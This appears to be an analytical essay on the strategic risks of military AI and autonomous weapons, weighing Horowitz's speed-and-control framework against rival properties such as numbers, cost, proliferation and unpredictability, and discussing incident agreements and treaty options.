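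In the theory, the hype period and the trust gap are followed by a third stage, in which experience brings people's trust into line with a technology's performance. Horowitz thinks the hype period is the most dangerous for stability, because automation bias is worst then. Too little trust can also be dangerous, since a government might reject software that would have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. He adds that slightly too little trust might be useful in missile warning, because it would keep officers checking.

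The risk also depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves very slowly, militaries will not use it for nuclear tasks, and if it improves quickly, they may get reliable systems sooner. The worst case is a system that performs well enough to create enthusiasm but is still unsafe. Autocratic governments may take more risks with such a system, since they distrust their own officers and might prefer a machine that cannot disobey. Much also depends on whether careful training can prevent accidents in complicated systems or whether some are unavoidable, as "normal accident" theory holds.

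Horowitz's theory predicts that countries with vulnerable nuclear forces, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, should be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia fits this prediction less well, because it has a large nuclear force that would be very hard to destroy, yet it has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than the United States has. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. The explanation is plausible, but it means that a country's confidence in its ability to launch a second strike is not enough to predict what it will do. The theory is also hard to test because outsiders cannot easily measure a government's confidence, and governments have reasons to hide their doubts.

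### An autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz thinks confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to avoid a war neither wants, could help somewhat. They include sharing information, allowing observers, agreeing on rules for encounters between their forces and limiting the readiness of those forces. Another would be a commitment to keep people in control of nuclear launches. The countries most tempted to automate launches would be the least likely to sign it, because they fear losing their leaders before anyone could order a launch.

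Horowitz's more original proposal is an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the 1972 agreement, the two navies stopped simulating attacks on each other's ships, used agreed signals and met every year to discuss incidents. Horowitz thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. A version for autonomous systems would encourage governments to share information about the systems they deploy and to notify each other when something goes wrong.

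In the earlier example, 2% of mistaken engagements led to war. If an agreed way of explaining accidents reduced that to 1%, it would lower the risk of war as much as halving the number of mistakes. It might also be easier to arrange, since neither side would have to open its software to inspection. Each side would build a reputation for honesty by reporting minor incidents truthfully, which would give the other a reason to believe its account of a serious one.

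Horowitz acknowledges that the agreement would work best in peacetime. In war, a government would have a strong incentive to call a deliberate attack an accident. Even in peacetime, explaining its software's failures would show a rival where the software was weak, and might help the rival build more reliable weapons. Verification is harder still for AI that advises leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no one can currently verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation.

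Some safety measures may help even if only one side adopts them. Breaking Defense describes a tabletop game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, on how American uncrewed craft could avoid collisions and escalation with Chinese ones. Participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own craft even if China refused to, or agreed to rules and then violated them. A Chinese captain who knows how an American drone will behave at close range is less likely to mistake a turn for an attack, whatever rules China's own drones follow.

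## Whether speed and human control are the right two properties

Much of the escalation in RAND's wargame depended on the absence of crews, which may matter as much as speed or human control. Other writers have made similar arguments about large numbers, low cost, easy copying and unpredictability. Which of these properties counts as "defining" depends on what the word means.

### Three tests of "defining"

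A property could define autonomous weapons because every autonomous weapon has it, because other weapons lack it, or because it changes strategic outcomes, such as whether a government attacks or backs down. For nuclear weapons, the explosive release of nuclear energy meets all three criteria. Long range meets only the third. Some nuclear artillery shells flew no more than about 30 kilometres, and some conventional missiles fly much farther. But long range transformed the Cold War by letting each side threaten the other's cities at short notice, so a property can matter to strategists without showing which weapons belong to the class.

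All autonomous weapons reduce human control over the choice of individual targets, but they don't all reduce other kinds of control. Whether a weapon reduces control also depends on what it is compared with. For example, a navy gains control if it replaces contact mines with autonomous weapons that attack only warships and that it can switch off.

Limited human control is less clearly unique to autonomous weapons. Other weapons do not select their own targets, apart from mines, which the Pentagon's directive excludes. But pilots cannot recall a homing missile either, and they may know little about what surrounds its target. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, Gill wrote that the prospect of losing human control could eventually set AI-enabled weapons apart. Yet Phalanx, which he had just listed among the automatic weapons that militaries have used for decades, already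 selects targets without a person. His claim is more convincing if it means that people may lose control in many more places and against many more kinds of target.

Operational speed is neither common to all autonomous weapons nor unique to them, since some are slow and hypersonic missiles also leave leaders less time to respond. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, examines swarms and hypersonic weapons together and argues that AI mostly worsens the destabilising effects of existing weapons.

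Fast missiles and autonomous launch reduce a defender's time in different ways. From 500 kilometres away, a missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives in about 28 minutes, and one flying at 1,700 metres a second arrives in about 5, which gives the defender 23 minutes less warning. If an attacker instead saves 23 minutes by removing human approval before launch, the defender still has 28 minutes after the launch but has had less time to move or hide beforehand. Both changes therefore matter to the crew of a mobile launcher, who need time to move, but the fast missile is the greater concern for a president deciding whether to believe a warning.

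Speed therefore has to earn its place by its effect on outcomes. So do its rivals, because none of them is universal or unique.

| Rival property | An autonomous weapon without it | Another weapon with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Large numbers at low cost** | A large robotic submarine | Artillery shells |
| **No soldiers at risk** | A Phalanx gun on a crewed warship | A cruise missile |
| **Easy copying and spread** | A stealthy robotic combat aircraft | The Kalashnikov rifle |
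| **Unpredictability** | A gun that follows simple fixed rules | A drifting sea mine |

### Numbers without operators

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known case for the importance of numbers. His *Robots in war* (2016) argued that the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons would come from their scalability, not from superiority in combat. A weapon is scalable in his sense if its owner can increase its effect just by having more of it. A few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons, whereas a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers to carry them and something close to a whole country to support those soldiers.

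Russell (2022) described a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He thought a shipping container could hold a million of them. A 12-metre container holds about 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per drone, so they would only just fit, with no packaging. He called the scenario speculative. In his view, such drones would be weapons of mass destruction that could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity, and their owner could go from killing ten people to killing a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold.

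Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about such attacks. Paul Scharre, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), objected that the film depended on several doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction and fail to keep them from terrorists, that the terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks, and that nobody would have an effective defence. In IEEE Spectrum, Scharre added that tiny drones are fragile and that militaries would work much harder on defences if the threat became that serious. He told Breaking Defense that jamming, microwaves, nets and bullets all work against small drones. A net would still stop a drone that has no control link to jam.

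Russell's reply is more about mass production than defences. He told Britain's Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), a House of Lords inquiry, that Islamic State could convert civilian drones but could not have set up a factory to make millions of them. He also conceded that a group with only a few drones would do better to have people fly them, at least for the foreseeable future. Russell and Scharre therefore disagree partly about whether governments would build these weapons in huge numbers. If they did, Russell expects the drones to cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and to spread through the arms trade as rifles have.

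For a small group, the ability to use large numbers of weapons is a consequence of reduced human control. Russell's argument rests on the fact that the drones need no supervision, and World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) points out that terrorists could use only a few remotely piloted weapons but a very large number of autonomous ones. A state's numbers depend less on reduced control. If 1,000 searching drones need 34 reviewers, as in the earlier example, 10,000 would need about 334. An army could find that many people and keep human approval, but a million drones would need more than 33,000.

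The number of weapons also affects the outcome of an attack, and an analyst who considered only speed and control would miss this. A defence that can shoot down 200 drones stops an entire raid of 200, but only a fifth of a raid of 1,000. This holds even if the drones are slow and a person has approved every target.

### No soldiers at risk

Altmann and Sauer give three reasons why autonomous weapons could tempt a government into a deliberate attack. Sending machines keeps the attacker's soldiers safe, which lowers the political risk, especially in a democracy. Small drones can be cheap enough to throw away. A swarm can attack from many directions at once and keep going after losing some of its members. Altmann and Sauer cite an American test in October 2016 in which 103 Perdix micro-drones made decisions collectively and re-formed the swarm when it was disrupted.

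They concede that none of these factors is radically new by itself, and that governments won't necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap. Their argument depends on the combination. In the first-strike model, casualty avoidance and low cost raise the value of striking first, while swarms that overwhelm defences lower the value of being struck first. Both changes lower the threshold for attacking, even if decision cycles get no faster. Altmann and Sauer expect the small drones in a swarm to carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, which is enough to kill a political leader or damage a radar antenna.

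Gill thinks "wars without body bags" will appeal to rich countries with ageing populations that dislike conflict. Russell doubts such wars are possible, because he thinks wars end when one or both sides can no longer bear the death and destruction. If machines could settle a war by destroying other machines, he writes, governments could settle it with a game of tiddlywinks instead. He also told the Lords committee that autonomous weapons keep a country's soldiers safe only if the enemy has none. He thought drones flown by people had probably raised casualties in Ukraine, where both armies have them, by dropping grenades into trenches and guiding artillery.

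Russell's objections are good reasons to doubt that autonomous weapons would make a long war between equals less bloody. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a government would start a war because it expected its losses to be small, particularly against an opponent without such weapons. That expectation could influence the decision even if it were wrong.

The absence of soldiers at risk is a separate property from speed and human control, since a person can fly a drone slowly, with full control over every shot, from another continent. But it is a property of uncrewed weapons in general, and autonomy adds to it only when it lets a military withdraw people who would otherwise be near the fighting. That would help pilots of small attack drones, who often work within range of enemy artillery, more than pilots of large satellite-linked drones, who are usually out of danger already.

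### Copying and spread

Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because a country needs uranium or plutonium, special factories and years of work to make one. Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons don't have these constraints, because autonomy is mostly software, which a rival can copy or steal. Much of the hardware comes from civilian industry. By 2017 the price of lidar, a laser sensor that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Altmann and Sauer thought a country able to build armed drones could already make one fire automatically when simple software recognised a pattern.

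A military that copies a weapon's software still needs the rest of the weapon. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that sensors and munitions largely determine what the weapon can do. A stolen classifier also keeps its original training, so one that recognises Russian tanks may be useless to Russia. Horowitz adds that integrating a new technology with what a military already has can take a long time. For example, Robert Fulton offered the British Admiralty a submarine roughly a century before German submarines became a serious threat in the First World War.

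Russell told the Lords committee that the spread of software that can direct a weapon is hard to stop, but that inspectors could detect large-scale manufacture. The Chemical Weapons Convention is already meant to keep civilian chemicals out of weapons, and he thinks a similar system could be used to monitor the supply of drone parts. A war economy makes this harder, because a factory that produces millions of piloted drones could also produce autonomous ones.

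Speed and human control can explain why a government wants autonomous weapons, but not whether it can get them. According to Altmann and Sauer, the number of countries with armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. Most of the obstacles those countries overcame concerned money, engineering and exports. Horowitz's 2019 article covers arms races as well as crises, but his two properties leave out much of what determines how fast the weapons spread in an arms race.

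### Unpredictability and opacity

Russell argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons fighting each other would have to adapt quickly, because an opponent can defeat a machine whose behaviour it can predict. The same adaptability would make the weapons hard for their owners to predict and control. If he is right, better engineering could not make the weapons more predictable without also making them easier to beat. The argument applies better to manoeuvres than to the choice of targets, since a drone could dodge unpredictably and still attack only vehicles on a fixed list.

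Russell told the Lords committee that researchers had made image recognition software classify a plastic turtle as a rifle by putting markings on it. Newer software may resist this trick, but an opponent has good reason to look for others. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), existing regulations for autonomous weapons suit older systems that follow fixed rules but do not address the opacity of modern AI.

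Horowitz (2019) treats uncertainty as something that interacts with speed and control rather than as a third characteristic. For a weapon's owner that seems right, because how well people understand a weapon's behaviour affects how much control a given limit provides. Suppose two commanders each send a weapon to search ten square kilometres of sea for ten minutes. The first commander's weapon reliably attacks only warships, while the second's sometimes attacks ferries for reasons nobody understands. The commanders have set identical limits, but the first has much more control.

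A rival's uncertainty comes mostly from secrecy, so it remains even if the owner's engineers understand every line of the code. Making the software easier to explain would help the owner, but it would help the rival only if the owner shared the explanation. This part of opacity is not just a matter of human control, and it also applies to old weapons with simple rules.

Making unpredictability the defining property would also cause a practical problem, because a government could promise never to build autonomous weapons and give up only weapons that may never exist. Russell told the Lords committee that Britain had come close to defining them this way. As he described it, the British definition counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent", and classed weapons that followed identifiable rules as automated. Phalanx and Harpy would not be autonomous under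 that definition.

In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, James Johnson expects range, accuracy, mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to reinforce one another. This list is probably closer to how a real swarm would fight, since a thousand drones that can't coordinate may get in each other's way. But with six interacting properties, almost any outcome will fit some combination, which makes the account hard to prove wrong. Horowitz's shorter list leaves more out but leads to clearer predictions.

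### Acceleration instead of autonomy

In *Governing Acceleration*, a 2026 article in Oxford Political Review, Oxford undergraduate Anisha Mohammed questions whether autonomous weapons are the right subject at all. Mohammed writes of military AI systems that "their defining feature is not autonomy, but acceleration", and observes that commanders and politicians still have formal authority over the use of force, but software increasingly determines which options they see first and how urgent these look. A recommendation with a high confidence score can make disagreement seem reckless and delay seem incompetent, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not stop software from influencing decisions in these ways.

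This argument is persuasive as a description of decision-support systems, and it explains how people can lose effective control without any change in the rules. But acceleration has the same weaknesses as speed when used as a definition. Software that predicts when an engine will need repair is military AI, but it does not hurry anyone into a strike, and the telegraph and radar sped up decisions long before AI. The argument also fits weapons less well. When a drone selects targets because jamming has cut its link, a person loses formal authority over each attack for a reason other than speed.

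Much of what Mohammed describes isn't really acceleration either. Suppose an officer has a day to choose among three targets, but software has already discarded 300 others and shows only the evidence for its choices. The officer has plenty of time but still depends on the software's judgment. Mohammed proposes deliberate delays for especially risky decisions, mandatory human review before major escalation, and independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations. An independent team would help this officer far more than a delay would.

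Horowitz (2026) describes the same problem more precisely when he claims that AI uniquely combines speed with overconfidence and delegated judgment. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slower, deliberate thinking (System 2). Time pressure pushes leaders toward intuition, which makes them less likely to question computer output presented with confidence.

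Speed, overconfidence and delegated judgment are not distinctive individually, but their combination seems to be distinctive of automation in general. A hypersonic missile adds speed but involves no automated advice, and people can delegate judgment to a calculator without time pressure. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 faced all three, with a computer that followed programmed rules. AI extends the combination to tasks that older software could not do, such as ranking targets from thousands of images.

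Mohammed and Horowitz both locate the danger in the person who still makes the decision, but their explanations lead to different predictions. Giving an officer ten more minutes should prevent many mistakes if the main cause is lack of time, but it will help little if the main cause is overconfidence, unless the officer uses the time to get independent information. Horowitz's account also implies that the danger will change as people gain experience with a system, whereas acceleration alone gives no reason to expect the danger to fall if the system's speed stays the same.

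Horowitz had moved toward this view well before 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, from a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues wrote that some of AI's biggest effects on peace would come from trusting algorithms with choices that only people used to make, not from "killer robots".

### Different properties, different treaties

Speed and human control are most useful for analyzing a crisis between two well-armed rivals whose autonomous weapons are near each other. The outcome depends heavily on whether either government can safely wait and whether its leaders can stop their own weapons, and the two properties directly affect both. They are less useful for predicting whether a strong country will attack a weak one, which may depend more on expected casualties and cost, or whether an armed group could kill thousands of people,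 which depends on the number of weapons and who can get them.

The choice of properties also affects what a treaty should restrict. If reduced control is the main danger, governments could require a physical gap between a piloted drone's onboard computer and the circuits that fire its weapon. Russell proposed this to the Lords committee because the gap would make it nearly impossible to turn the drone into an autonomous weapon by changing its software. Drones built this way could still be cheap and numerous, and they would still put none of their owner's soldiers at risk.

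If the main danger is the number of weapons, a minimum size makes more sense than a rule about speed or human control. In late 2019, Russell and a group of advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons met in Boston and considered a ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 was a precedent. It banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that blew up inside the body. A similar rule could prevent swarms of tiny drones that hunt people, while letting the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

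A size limit would barely reduce the risks that Horowitz links to speed and human control, since large autonomous submarines and aircraft are the weapons most likely to encounter a rival's forces in a crisis. Russell thought such a limit was better than no agreement but far from ideal. He expected manufacturers to keep pressing for smaller weapons, and he feared that governments would come to accept the principle that a machine may decide whom to kill.
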